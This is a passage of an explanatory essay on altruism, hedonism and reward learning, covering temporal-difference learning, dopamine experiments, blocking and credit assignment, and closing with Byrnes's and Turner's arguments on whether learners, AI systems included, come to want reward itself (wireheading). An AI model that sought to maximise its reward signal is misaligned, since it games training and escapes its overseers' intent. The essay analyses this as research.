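Garson takes roughly this view. He accepts another of Stich's objections, that selection doesn't always produce the best available design, but says the evolutionary argument was never meant to be decisive. Citing the philosopher Armin Schulz, he suggests combining it with evidence from neuroscience and social psychology. Even if the evolutionary argument failed completely, hedonists would still have to explain the results of Batson's experiments and why so many people refuse the experience machine.

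### Altruism that comes from culture

Even if some people are altruistic, natural selection may not be the whole explanation. Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, assumes for the sake of argument that Batson's experiments succeeded and asks to whom the results apply. The participants were all Americans, and nearly all were college students. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan found in 2010 that, where good cross-cultural data exist, people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies often give unusual results. Americans are often unusual even within this group. Altruism might therefore, like skill at throwing an American football, be common in some societies and rare or absent in others.

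This requires that people can acquire new ultimate desires. Stich imagines a teenager, Tom, who decides to go for a long run every day because he wants to join the US Olympic track team. He eventually realises that he will never be fast enough, but he still wants to run and no longer thinks of it as a means to anything else. Stich also imagines Emma, who as a child obeys her community's moral rules because she fears that God will punish her. She later stops expecting punishment but still wants to obey some of the rules. Desires like these would be common unless the mind kept track of why it formed each instrumental desire and deleted the desire when the reason disappeared.

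A hedonist would say that Tom runs because he enjoys it. Stich sets this aside because he has already assumed that altruism exists, which makes hedonism false. That is fair given his purpose, but Tom and Emma therefore can't be used as independent evidence against hedonism. Someone might also object that a desire that began as a means can never become ultimate. Stich answers that the debate about altruism is about what sustains a desire now. If a person wants someone else to be well and doesn't believe this will satisfy any of her other desires, both sides would call her desire ultimate.

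He also describes a way for culture to produce ultimate desires without this intermediate stage. The philosopher Chandra Sripada proposed in 2007 that social norms are useful for coordinating behaviour. Several sets of norms may work equally well as long as everyone in a community follows the same one. Selection may therefore have given people a mechanism that identifies the local norms and produces ultimate desires to follow them. If those norms required helping in certain circumstances, people would acquire ultimate desires to help in them, and these desires would differ between communities with different norms. Explaining what people want would therefore require local history and culture as well as evolution.

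Stich allows that some altruistic desires might come from culture while others, such as the desire for one's own child to be well, are inborn. This seems more plausible than a single origin for all of them. Sober and Wilson's argument is strongest where a particular kind of help has mattered in nearly every generation and failing to provide it greatly reduces reproductive success. Other kinds of help increase reproductive success only sometimes, and someone who helped every stranger, whatever the danger, would probably leave fewer descendants than someone more selective. Selection may therefore favour different motives depending on whom a person is helping and under what circumstances.

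### What selection can build into a learner

The two theories compared so far, hedonism and altruism, are about what people ultimately want. Reinforcement hedonism is about what keeps those desires in place, and its rival is the theory that something other than pleasure, or something in addition to it, does so. Garson argues that Sober and Wilson's argument doesn't apply to reinforcement hedonism.

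Sober and Wilson could assume that their two designs used the same amount of energy because the designs differed only in the content of their desires. But two mechanisms for sustaining desires might need different brain machinery and use different amounts of energy. Without knowing more about that machinery, nobody can say that selection would favour the mechanism that doesn't rely on pleasure.

Garson is right that the argument doesn't transfer as it stands, but part of the worry about reliability does. According to reinforcement hedonism, a parent would lose her desire to care for her child if it stopped being associated with pleasure. A baby who cries every night for three months is a fairly severe test of this. Garson could say that the parent still enjoys imagining her child well and happy, as his monk enjoys imagining sex. But if most parents keep caring for their children through long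 periods when neither the work nor the thought of it gives them much pleasure, something else is probably sustaining the desire. Selection might have made such desires slow to fade, or inborn.

Selection could also have changed which events count as rewards. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto explored this with simulations in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They gave simulated animals a reward function, a rule for how much reward each situation produces, and let them learn from it over a lifetime. They then scored each animal's fitness by how much it ate, and searched a large set of reward functions for those that led to the highest fitness.

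One of their simulated worlds contained boxes that could hold food. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of an animal's life, so opening boxes did not increase its fitness before then. The best reward functions still gave some reward for open boxes as well as for eating. Animals with these reward functions learned to open boxes while the boxes were empty, and were ready when the food appeared. Animals rewarded only for eating could not start learning to open boxes until then. The best reward for a learner with a limited lifetime can therefore differ from the fitness measure that selection acts on.

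These animals were simple programs in a small artificial world, and the simulations don't show which rewards human evolution produced. But they suggest an option that Sober and Wilson's comparison leaves out. Selection could have made a baby's smile rewarding in itself and left the parent to learn the rest, instead of supplying a finished desire for the child's welfare or a fixed belief that helping will feel good. Whether the parent came to want the baby to be well, or only to see more smiles, would depend on how the parent learned.

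## How learned value moves from rewards to the things that predict them

Natural selection could make a baby's smile rewarding from birth, but a particular friend's ringtone or a banknote has to gain its value through experience. The leading account of this process is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. The learner raises its estimate of a thing's value when what comes next is better than expected, and lowers it when what comes next is worse. What comes next may itself have only learned value, so value can spread back from a reward through a chain of events.

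### The temporal-difference rule

The learner estimates how much reward is still to come, with later rewards counting for less. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, write the value V of a moment t as

V(t) = the expected value of r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size, and a reward two steps away counts for 0.81.

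A learner could check its estimate by waiting until every reward had arrived and adding them up, but in the meantime it would have to remember which estimates needed correcting. The temporal-difference rule avoids the wait. If the estimates are right, the value of this moment equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next moment, so the learner can work out an error after a single step:

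error = reward + discount × next value − current value

The first term is the reward that arrives at this step, which may be zero. The next value is the learner's present estimate for the situation that follows, and the current value is its estimate for the situation it is in now. The learner then multiplies the error by a fixed fraction, called the learning rate, and adds the result to the current value.

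At nineteen, the woman does not yet care about her friend. Each evening, she sees his face, they share a meal, the meal brings a reward of 1, and the evening ends. The values of his face and the meal both start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. On the first evening, the meal has no value yet when she sees his face, so the value of his face stays at 0. The reward then produces an error of 1, and the meal's value rises to 0.5. On the second evening, his face leads to a meal with a value of 0.5, so the error for his face is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The value of his face rises by half of that, to 0.225.

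| Evening | Error at his face | New value of his face | Error at the meal | New value of the meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

She never gets a reward at the moment she sees his face, yet after three evenings his face has about half the value of the meal.

Suppose she later runs into him and they go for a meal. Nothing predicted the meeting, so the moment before it has a value of about 0, and the error when she sees him is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The meal, which produced the whole error when she hardly knew him, now produces none.

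### Dopamine responses move from juice to light

If dopamine neurons signal this error, their response should move in the same way. Schultz and colleagues describe recordings from single neurons in monkeys. Each monkey got a drop of juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of its dopamine neurons fired briefly just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dipped as usual for a missing reward, just when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Nothing happened in between, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of the time.

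The rule reproduces all of this only if we assume that the light sets off a separate signal for each later time step and that each signal has its own value. Schultz and colleagues admitted that virtually nothing was known about how a brain might do this.

These recordings compared the beginning of training with the end. In many versions of the rule, value should first reach the moment just before the juice, then the moment before that, so the dopamine response should shift gradually back towards the light during training. For years experimenters looked for this shift without finding it. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (2017) reported another mismatch. In simple versions of the rule, the response to a predicted reward should shrink as the response to the cue grows. In mice, the response to the reward shrank within a single session, but the response to the odour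 that predicted it took weeks to grow, much longer than the mice took to learn the task.

*A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning* (Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2020) did find the slide. The group trained inexperienced mice to expect water after an odour, with a longer delay between the two than in their earlier work. As each mouse learned, the peak of its dopamine response moved towards the odour by an average of about 4 milliseconds per trial. The mice's movements could have explained this, but their anticipatory licking peaked almost a second after the dopamine did and did not shift. The group suggests that others missed the slide because it is small, varies in speed between animals, and is hard to see when a new odour causes a response of its own. The published version of the paper, *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (Amo, Matias and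 colleagues, 2022), reports the shift both in the activity of the cells and in the dopamine they release. Some versions of the rule predict no gradual slide, so failing to find one would not have refuted them all. Finding it is still good evidence for the rule, because few other theories would have led anyone to look.

In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward with pulses of light that activated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens of mice. The pulses followed one odour on 75% of trials and never followed another. Dopamine neurons gradually began to respond to the first odour, and their activity dipped when the pulses did not follow it. Both effects were small, about 5% of the size of the response to unexpected water.

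The training had strengthened the response to the odour in one class of accumbens neurons, and these neurons stayed active through the delay, as a signal of value should. The group then stimulated the same class of neurons in untrained mice. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and fell when it stopped, as the rule requires if activity in these neurons represents value. The responses also gave an estimate of the discount, 0.53 per second. One earlier study of mice had found 0.56, though another found about 0.9. So the circuit can compute a temporal-difference error, but the brain may also learn in other ways.

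### Tokens, money and other learned rewards

If a thing with learned value can pass that value on, animals should be able to learn from it without any primary reward. They do so in second-order conditioning. An animal first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then stops giving food and plays a tone before the light, and the animal begins to respond to the tone as well. Schultz and colleagues list this among the effects their model explains.

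With the same learning rate and discount as before, and a light that has reached a value of 1, the first pairing of the tone with the light produces an error of 0.9 at the tone and raises the tone's value to 0.45. But no food follows the light, so the light's value drops to 0.5. The tone's value is still 0.45 after the second pairing, then falls to about 0.34 after the third and about 0.23 after the fourth. Because the light loses value during these pairings, second-order conditioning should occur but then fade unless the food comes back.

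A conditioned reinforcer is something that was once neutral and now strengthens whatever behaviour produces it. Therapists who teach autistic children often use praise or tokens in this way. A child gets a token straight after a correct answer and later exchanges tokens for something else, such as a toy. Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, suggests why this works. In experiments on neurons in the striatum, the larger region that contains the nucleus accumbens, dopamine strengthened a connection only if it arrived about 0.3 to 2 seconds after the neuron's input. A toy at the end of a lesson comes far too late for that. But if the token has a learned value of 0.8 and the child was expecting 0.1, the token causes a prediction error of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.62, as soon as the child sees it. Cesarano offers this as a hypothesis to test. If it is right, a child should learn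 nothing new from a token they fully expect.

When the reward is money, learned value can move back through much longer chains of predictors. In *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues* (Gao, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), 73 adults chose between pairs of symbols 240 times while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. The better symbol earned the word "Correct" 80% of the time in one pair and 70% in the other. People who did well received a cash bonus. In the first half of training, a brain wave that researchers associate with better-than-expected outcomes appeared when people saw "Correct". In the second half, it appeared when they saw the symbols instead. The shift was larger in people who learned faster.

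Some researchers think this wave marks any important event, because an unexpected physical punishment can also produce it. It is also a much less direct measure than a recording from a dopamine neuron. If it does reflect prediction errors, though, the experiment shows value moving between things that are all several steps from a primary reward. The word "Correct" predicted money, which the participants valued because of what they had bought with it in the past.

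Dopamine neurons can take account of later rewards in sequences of this kind. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) describes a task in which monkeys could earn several rewards over a series of steps. At each step, the neurons' responses closely matched the difference between the sum of the future rewards and what the monkey had expected.

People must have some way of revising value besides the temporal-difference rule. Someone who reads that a banknote has gone out of circulation immediately stops wanting it. A learner with only the temporal-difference rule would have to try to spend the note and fail several times before it stopped valuing it.

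### When the reward stops

Suppose the meal's value has reached 1 and the value of his face 0.9, and the evenings continue but the meals stop being rewarding. The first such meal brings an error of −1, and the meal's value falls from 1 to 0.5. After the second it is 0.25. The value of his face stays at 0.9 on the first evening, because the meal still had its full value when she saw him, then drops to 0.675 on the second and 0.45 on the third. Psychologists call this extinction. Qian, Burrell and colleagues observed it in mice that had learned to expect water after an odour (*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, 2025). Over three sessions without water, the mice licked less and less when they smelled the odour, and their dopamine response to it shrank. Both recovered when the water returned.

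Under this rule, a predictor loses its value if reward stops following it. Slower learning only delays the loss. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.5, an unrewarding meal would take 69 evenings to lose half its value, or well over a year of weekly meals.

So although the rule explains well why predictors of reward attract people, it explains poorly why people keep caring when the reward has gone. Suppose the woman's friend develops dementia and her visits become sad and tiring. She might keep visiting him for years and care just as much about how he is. Even if the visits still bring some reward, such as a moment when he recognises her, the rule implies that her attachment should shrink to match it, and it's far from obvious that it would.

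Absence alone doesn't change a thing's value, because the rule updates that value only when the learner encounters the thing again. If her friend moves abroad and she never sees him, the value of his face stays the same, while the café where she used to see him loses value each time she goes and he isn't there. This may be part of the reason some bonds outlast contact, but it protects her attachment only until she sees him again, when an unrewarding meeting could weaken it.

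The rule also produces an attraction that fits neither definition of desire neatly. A simple temporal-difference learner stores one number for his face and another for the meal, but no record that one leads to the other. Its attraction to his face is not instrumental, because it doesn't depend on a belief about the meal. But the attraction lasts only while reward maintains it. Reinforcement hedonism describes ultimate desires in the same way, except that pleasure maintains them instead of the reward signal.

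Real animals keep some of what they learned after extinction. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, taught mice that two tones were each followed by sugar water half of the time, and then played the tones without sugar until the mice stopped licking. When the sugar came back, the mice responded to the tones again within a few trials, much faster than they had first learned to. The single number in the worked example can't represent what they had retained. One common explanation is that the animal forms a second memory, "no reward in this situation", which competes with the first. Jeong and colleagues explain it differently, using a theory that would replace the temporal-difference rule.

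### Learning by looking back from rewards

The theory comes from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. A temporal-difference learner estimates what will follow a cue. In Namboodiri's model, an animal that gets a reward instead works out what came before it. Suppose the woman sees her friend twenty times in a month and has four wonderful evenings, all of them with him. Looking back, he was present on 100% of the wonderful evenings. Looking forward, only 20% of their meetings turn out wonderful. The animal stores the first figure and derives the second by Bayes' rule:

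P(reward given cue) = P(cue given reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

In her case this is 1 × 4/20, or 0.2. If the good evenings stop, P(reward) falls to zero and so does the forward prediction, but the backward figure stays at 100% because it changes only when a reward arrives. In the model, the mice relearned so quickly because they had kept this backward figure.

The model predicts, unusually, that an animal learns more from each reward when rewards are rarer. The animal updates the backward figure only when it gets a reward, but it updates the overall rates of rewards and cues all the time. Both can cover the same stretch of the past only if the animal makes up for less frequent updates with larger ones. If rewards come a tenth as often, it should learn ten times as much from each one.

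Burke, Taylor and colleagues tested this on thirsty mice in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026). A quarter-second tone came shortly before a drop of sugar water. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and had 50 trials a day, while another waited 600 seconds and had six. The first group needed 94 trials on average before they licked in response to the tone, and the second needed 8.8. The two groups took equally long in hours of training, so the extra trials made no difference. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

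Mice that had six trials a day at 60-second intervals learned slowly, and leaving them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes didn't help. This suggests that mice with widely spaced trials didn't learn faster just because having only six trials a day left them thirstier or gave them more time to consolidate each one. The rule does underestimate how many trials mice need when the trials are an hour apart. It predicts 1.3, and the mice took 3.6.

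The group also gave some mice the sugar after only half of the tones, which doubled the time between rewards without changing the time between tones. These mice learned after 45 rewards, about half the usual number. Their dopamine responses are a further problem for the standard theory. Under that theory, once a cue predicts reward, dopamine should dip when the reward fails to come. The mice showed dopamine responses to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dips appeared only after about 107.

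Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, also argue that learning depends on how much a cue reduces uncertainty about the wait for a reward, rather than on the number of pairings. They divide the reward rate during the cue by the overall reward rate, and the logarithm of this ratio is the information the cue conveys. If food always follows a 10-second cue and comes every 100 seconds, the ratio is 10. The reviewers of *Information, certainty, and learning* point out that a 100-second cue with food every 1,000 seconds has the same ratio, so animals should need the same number of trials in both cases.

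Balsam and colleagues tested the idea on rats that got food only when a tone was off. When the silent periods were longer, the rats needed more pellets to learn when to expect food, although theories based on pairing suggest that longer periods, with more food in each, should help. Longer silences make food more common overall, so the end of a tone carries less information. Across 14 arrangements of tones and food, the difference in how much the rats responded with the tone on and off increased linearly with this information.

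Burke's results with mice also count against part of this account. When sugar followed only half of the tones, the mice needed half as many rewards to learn as when it followed every tone. They should have needed the same number, because the tone time and the total time per reward both double, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

### The case for prediction errors

In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) accept that the original prediction-error theory is probably too simple, but argue that the theory still explains more than its rivals. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, a reply to Namboodiri's group, also defends the theory, comparing it to the ideal gas law, which is extremely useful even though no real gas obeys it exactly. It also notes that programs using variants of the theory's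 learning rule have outperformed people at complex tasks, which is good evidence that the rule is powerful but not that brains use it. The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* argues that simple extensions of the theory can account for some of the findings that challenge it, but that others are more fundamentally inconsistent with it.

Qian and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate the two theories. Once their mice expected water after odour A, the experimenters began giving extra water. Some mice got it without warning, and others got it after a new odour. Odour A came before the same share of the rewards in both groups, so if mice learned only by looking back from rewards to what preceded them, both groups should have responded to odour A in the same way. But mice that got the extra water without warning licked less after odour A, and their dopamine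 response to it fell. Mice that got the extra water after the new odour licked as much as before, and their dopamine response to odour A fell by less.

The temporal-difference rule can explain the difference. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so odour A raises the expected value by less. This explanation works only if the learner represents the time between trials in the right way. A version that gives waiting no value predicts no change in either group, and a version with perfect timing predicts a fall in both. The researchers showed that a neural network could learn a suitable representation by itself, which partly answers the concern that they had chosen one to fit the data.

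Jeong and colleagues reply that the mice may have treated the two odours as partly alike. If every reward still follows some odour, a general link between odours and water would keep the response to odour A from weakening. They also report that Qian's type of network doesn't reproduce their own extinction results. Each side therefore needs an extra assumption to explain the other's experiment.

Burke's result seems the harder one to reconcile with the standard theory. Burke's group tried letting the learning rate grow with the time between rewards. This roughly fitted the behaviour, but the temporal-difference rule doesn't explain why the rate would grow. But Campbell's experiments are difficult to dismiss, because they show a circuit turning a signal of value into something very like a temporal-difference error. Both could be right if that circuit computes the error and some other process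 determines how much the animal learns from it. The neuroscientist Erin Calipari, who has proposed a different theory in which dopamine signals how noticeable an event is, told The Transmitter that nothing is wrong with the original data and that better tools have changed how people interpret them.

### What the dispute changes for the woman and her friend

In all three accounts, the woman learns to value something outside herself. Her friend gains value because good things follow him, because he came before good things, or because his arrival means the next good thing will come sooner.

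The accounts differ more about how she could lose this attachment. In Namboodiri's model, dull evenings with her friend would lower her expectations but leave the underlying link intact, while good evenings without him would weaken it. Jeong and colleagues tested this with a group of mice that kept getting sugar after the second tone but no longer got it after the first. When sugar followed the first tone again, these mice relearned the link as slowly as if it were new, and 40% never relearned it. Switching off the mice's dopamine neurons whenever the sugar arrived prevented the link from being erased.

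New friends don't seem to erase old ones in this way, and the theory may be able to explain why. In rats that had learned to expect sugar water after one cue and food pellets after another, getting one reward without its cue weakened only the cue for that reward. If an evening with this friend is a different kind of reward from an evening with anyone else, other people's company shouldn't weaken the link. But then her brain must already treat him as irreplaceable, and the theory doesn't explain how it came to do so.

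*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) complicates the idea that dopamine attaches value to cues. In three experiments, researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the animals learned which events followed which. The rats learned to connect each cue with whatever came next, even another cue with no value, but the cues did not gain value of their own. If people learn this way, the friend's face would attract the woman because it brings to mind something else she values, and the attraction would look more instrumental than the temporal-difference rule suggests. Whether she values the friend himself would then depend on which things in her world-model have value.

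## Why the credit for a reward usually goes to its outside cause

When an evening goes unexpectedly well, the woman is aware of her friend, the café, the joke he has just told and the glow she feels as she laughs. If she has read some neuroscience, she may also think about her dopamine neurons. The reward signal is a single quantity that doesn't indicate which of these produced it, so her brain has to assign the credit.

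The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, explains how this might work by dividing a learner into an agent, which makes plans to satisfy its desires, and a "little demon", which edits those desires. The demon is the update from the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. When a reward differs from what the agent's desires predicted, the demon raises or lowers the appeal of something in the agent's world-model. It has no concept of a friend or of where rewards come from, so it follows a rule of thumb, such as adjusting whatever the agent is thinking about at that moment. Together the two parts tend to collect reward, but the agent makes all the plans, and it wants whatever the demon has made appealing.

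### Having a concept, and having it in mind

An agent of this kind can want only what its world-model has a concept of. A person might find an unfamiliar pattern of sensations rewarding if she came across it, but she can't like it or plan to bring it about until she has a concept of it. A toddler has concepts of candy and her mother but not of a reward signal, so she can't come to want the signal, however often it fires. Rats probably never form that concept. This requirement does less to prevent a desire for pleasure, because even a small child has some notion of feeling nice.

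To get credit, the concept must also be in mind at the right time. Byrnes suggests that credit goes mainly to whatever slightly precedes the prediction error, which would make the reward signal a poor candidate. The woman sees her friend before she laughs, and the glow comes with the reward or just after it. This order also fits how neurons in the striatum learn, since dopamine strengthens an input only if it arrives shortly afterward.

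Credit or blame can't always go strictly to the preceding thought. Byrnes imagines walking down a street, thinking about last night's television, when someone punches him in the back. Under that rule, he would come to dread the programme. He supposes that attention usually turns to the pain and its likely cause before the brain assigns blame. But the same short delay would give a pleasant feeling time to enter the mind after a reward, so timing makes the feeling less likely to get the credit but doesn't rule it out.

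Credit can also go to the wrong outside cause. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and took them for love, then discovered that evening that she was coming down with flu.

### The first good predictor keeps the credit

Byrnes calls another condition "finders keepers". Once a learner predicts a reward accurately, the prediction error disappears and learning stops, so the concept that first predicted the reward keeps the credit. His example is someone who learns as a child that eating candy brings a certain reward, and learns years later that certain signals in her brain predict it too. She believes this, but the signals don't become appealing to her, because eating candy already predicts the reward and there is no error left to learn from.

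Psychologists call this effect blocking. Kamin (1967) demonstrated it in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* with hungry rats that pressed a bar for food. A few times a day, a noise or a light came on for three minutes and ended with a brief shock. Frightened rats press less, so Kamin measured their fear with a ratio that was 0.50 if the signal didn't affect pressing and 0 if the rats stopped altogether.

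One group of rats heard the noise before the shock 16 times, then had the noise and the light together before the shock 8 times. When Kamin turned on the light alone, their ratio was 0.45, almost the same as the 0.44 of rats that had never had the light paired with a shock. Rats that had only the eight joint trials had a ratio of 0.05. So eight pairings were enough to make a rat very afraid of the light, but they had almost no effect if the rat had already learned to expect a shock after the noise.

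The rats did notice the light. Across 153 animals, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 when Kamin first added the light to the noise. If he then left out the shock, the rats began treating the combination as safe after a single trial. A more sensitive test found a little fear of the light in blocked rats, all of it from the first joint trial. Kamin suggested that animals learn only when an event surprises them, perhaps because surprise makes them search their memory for what came before.

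Dopamine neurons follow the same pattern. In 2001, Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Wolfram Schultz showed monkeys a new picture next to one that already predicted juice, and another new picture next to one that had predicted nothing. Juice followed both pairs. The monkeys' dopamine neurons later responded much more to the second new picture than to the first, which had been redundant because the picture next to it already predicted the juice. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons just as a fully predicted sugar reward arrived, and the rats then learned about a redundant cue, which blocking would otherwise have prevented. So a dopamine burst can restart learning, although the 2020 experiments on rats leave open whether the cue gains value of its own or only becomes linked to the sugar.

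The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned Kamin's idea into a formula in 1972. The learner adds up the values of everything in mind and compares the total with the reward:

error = reward − sum of the values in mind

Each concept in mind then gains the error multiplied by its learning rate. The table applies this to Byrnes's example, with a learning rate of 0.25 for both concepts.

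| Situation | Candy and signal at the start | Reward | First error | After one trial | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy already predicts the reward | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Both concepts are new | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| The reward is unexpectedly large | 1 and 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 and 1 |

When the candy already has a value of 1, a reward of 1 leaves an error of 0, so if she now also thinks of "signal in my brain", that concept gains no value. If she had thought of both from the start, they would have shared the credit equally. An unexpected reward of 3 leaves an error of 2, so the concept can then gain value, as long as she has it in mind.

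Kamin's rats behaved much like this. When he trained the noise and light together from the start, the rats became afraid of both, with ratios of 0.25 for the noise and 0.05 for the light. When he first paired the noise alone with a weak shock, then added the light and made the shock four times stronger, the ratio for the light was 0.14, so most of the blocking had gone. Rats that had the strong shock throughout still showed blocking, with a ratio of 0.36, so the increase in the shock, and not its strength alone, had reduced the blocking.

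The credit need not be split equally. With a much fainter noise, rats trained on both signals from the start had a ratio of 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. The formula can represent this by giving the fainter signal a lower learning rate. Candy is much more noticeable than a theory about one's own brain, so it would probably get most of the credit even if both were present from the start.

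Kamin described blocking as robust and easy to reproduce, but in 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments that failed to find it using procedures similar or identical to published ones. The effect is real but evidently depends on details nobody fully understands, so it's risky to assume it operates every time a person has a good meal.

Competition for credit also helps to separate the value of the woman's friend from that of the café. Suppose an evening at the café with him brings a reward of 1, and coffee there alone brings 0. The only values that predict both rewards correctly are 1 for him and 0 for the café.

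But the same reasoning can assign the credit to pleasure instead. Suppose the glow is always in her mind just before a reward, that television comedies also give her the glow and a reward of 1, and that a dull evening with her friend brings neither. The values that predict all of this are 1 for the glow and 0 for her friend, so under the formula she comes to value the pleasure and not her friend. The result is different only if the glow usually comes too late to earn credit. Blocking is therefore a good explanation of why people don't crave dopamine, which they learn about late if at all, but the timing matters much more in the case of pleasure.

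### Which concepts can earn which credit

Brains also seem to have built-in biases about which causes they link to which effects. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a flash and a click at each lick. They made some rats ill with X-rays or a toxic salt and gave others electric shocks. Afterward, the rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste but not the flash and click, while the shocked rats did the opposite. All the rats had met the same signals at the same time, so timing and surprise can't explain the difference.

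Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that predicts nausea may receive information about tastes but not about sights and sounds. It could then learn to predict nausea only from tastes, even if something else would be a better predictor. Rats and people associate nausea with what they ate a few hours earlier. Byrnes points to evidence that neurons in the taste region of the cortex stay in a special chemical state for hours after they fire, which would allow the brain to link nausea to the earlier taste.

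If rewards work similarly, credit might tend to go to things a person can see, hear or taste rather than to an abstract idea such as "my reward signal". Byrnes offers this tentatively and says he is still confused about how it works. The bias can't be very strict, since people badly want abstract things such as doctorates and world peace. It would also do little to keep credit from going to pleasure, which people sense quite directly.

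### Weak and strong drives to wirehead

Under these conditions, the reward signal is unlikely to get the credit, but it could still get some. Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak wireheading drive from a strong one. A learner with the weak drive wants more reward, other things being equal, while a learner with the strong drive wants only more reward. Byrnes doubts that wanting reward is exactly the same as wanting to feel good, but if the two are roughly the same, almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one.

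Byrnes considers the strong drive trivially easy to avoid, because a learner avoids it as soon as anything other than reward has received credit even once. This follows from the definition, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who cared slightly about her friend and enormously about reward would still take the pill.

The weak drive is much harder to avoid. Over a lifetime, a person will sometimes be thinking about how she feels when something goes unexpectedly well, and the feeling will then get part of the credit. Byrnes can imagine engineers finding the concept of reward inside an AI system and disconnecting it from learning, but there is no sign that brains do this. The weak drive also fits people's answers to the experience machine thought experiment, in which more people were willing to give up reality when the difference in pleasure was larger.

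Even so, a person may feel no attraction to a particular source of reward. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is sure that it would give him very intense feelings, yet he is mostly indifferent when he imagines it. People become addicted to cocaine after using it but not after reading about it, because reading doesn't produce the reward that would make the thought of the drug appealing.

The woman is in the same position with the pill. She believes it would feel better than her friend's company, but her brain has never assigned it any credit. Still, to the extent that she already values feeling wonderful, hearing that the pill feels wonderful can change what she wants at once, just as news that a banknote has gone out of circulation can. Her refusal shows only that she values her friend more.

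### Turner's argument about learners in general

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) extends this way of thinking to many kinds of learners, including AI systems. Turner, an AI researcher who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning, says that he, like many in the field, used to assume that such learners try to maximise reward. He calls a learner a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses, for example, reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

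If you go out for pizza with friends and the first bite triggers a reward, credit goes to the thoughts that led you there, perhaps that it would be fun to see your friends, that the pizza shop was close, and that the slice in front of you was yours. None of these thoughts is about reward, so strengthening them doesn't make you want reward. If you had instead been thinking that the pizza would activate your reward circuitry, the reward would strengthen that thought and make you a little more of a reward optimizer. Turner accepts that some people develop this way, but expects reward to be a secondary motive for most.

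Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people and suggests replacing it with "cognition-updater". He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which was mostly about rubbish. The robot later works out that the button changes how it thinks, but a robot that cares about rubbish has no obvious reason to want that.

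Turner argues that people need not end up maximising reward, even though standard reinforcement learning theory includes proofs that certain learners do, because those proofs assume a learner that explores everything. If they applied to people, the high value of a drug on the other side of the world would spread back through the steps needed to reach it, until everyone set off to get it. No real learner tries every action, and doing so would soon kill it.

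Training selects for learners that get a lot of reward, but it need not produce learners that want reward, because it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, a robot that wants to reach red objects will do just as well as one that wants reward. Turner also points out that evolution selected people for spreading their genes without making them want to.

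Turner asks why a learner should start thinking about reward any more than about the blue walls of the room where it trains. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the desire for reward is automatic. But reward is present in every task that teaches the learner anything, including tasks outside the blue room. Turner concedes that, with a broad enough range of tasks, every task might strengthen thoughts about reward, while only one strengthened thoughts about rubbish. The pleasant feeling that accompanies both comedies and friends could get credit for the same reason.

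Turner also admits that pleasure matters to people. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. That seems right for pizza but much less plausible for a friend. Turner's essay doesn't explain this difference, which a theory of credit assignment should do.

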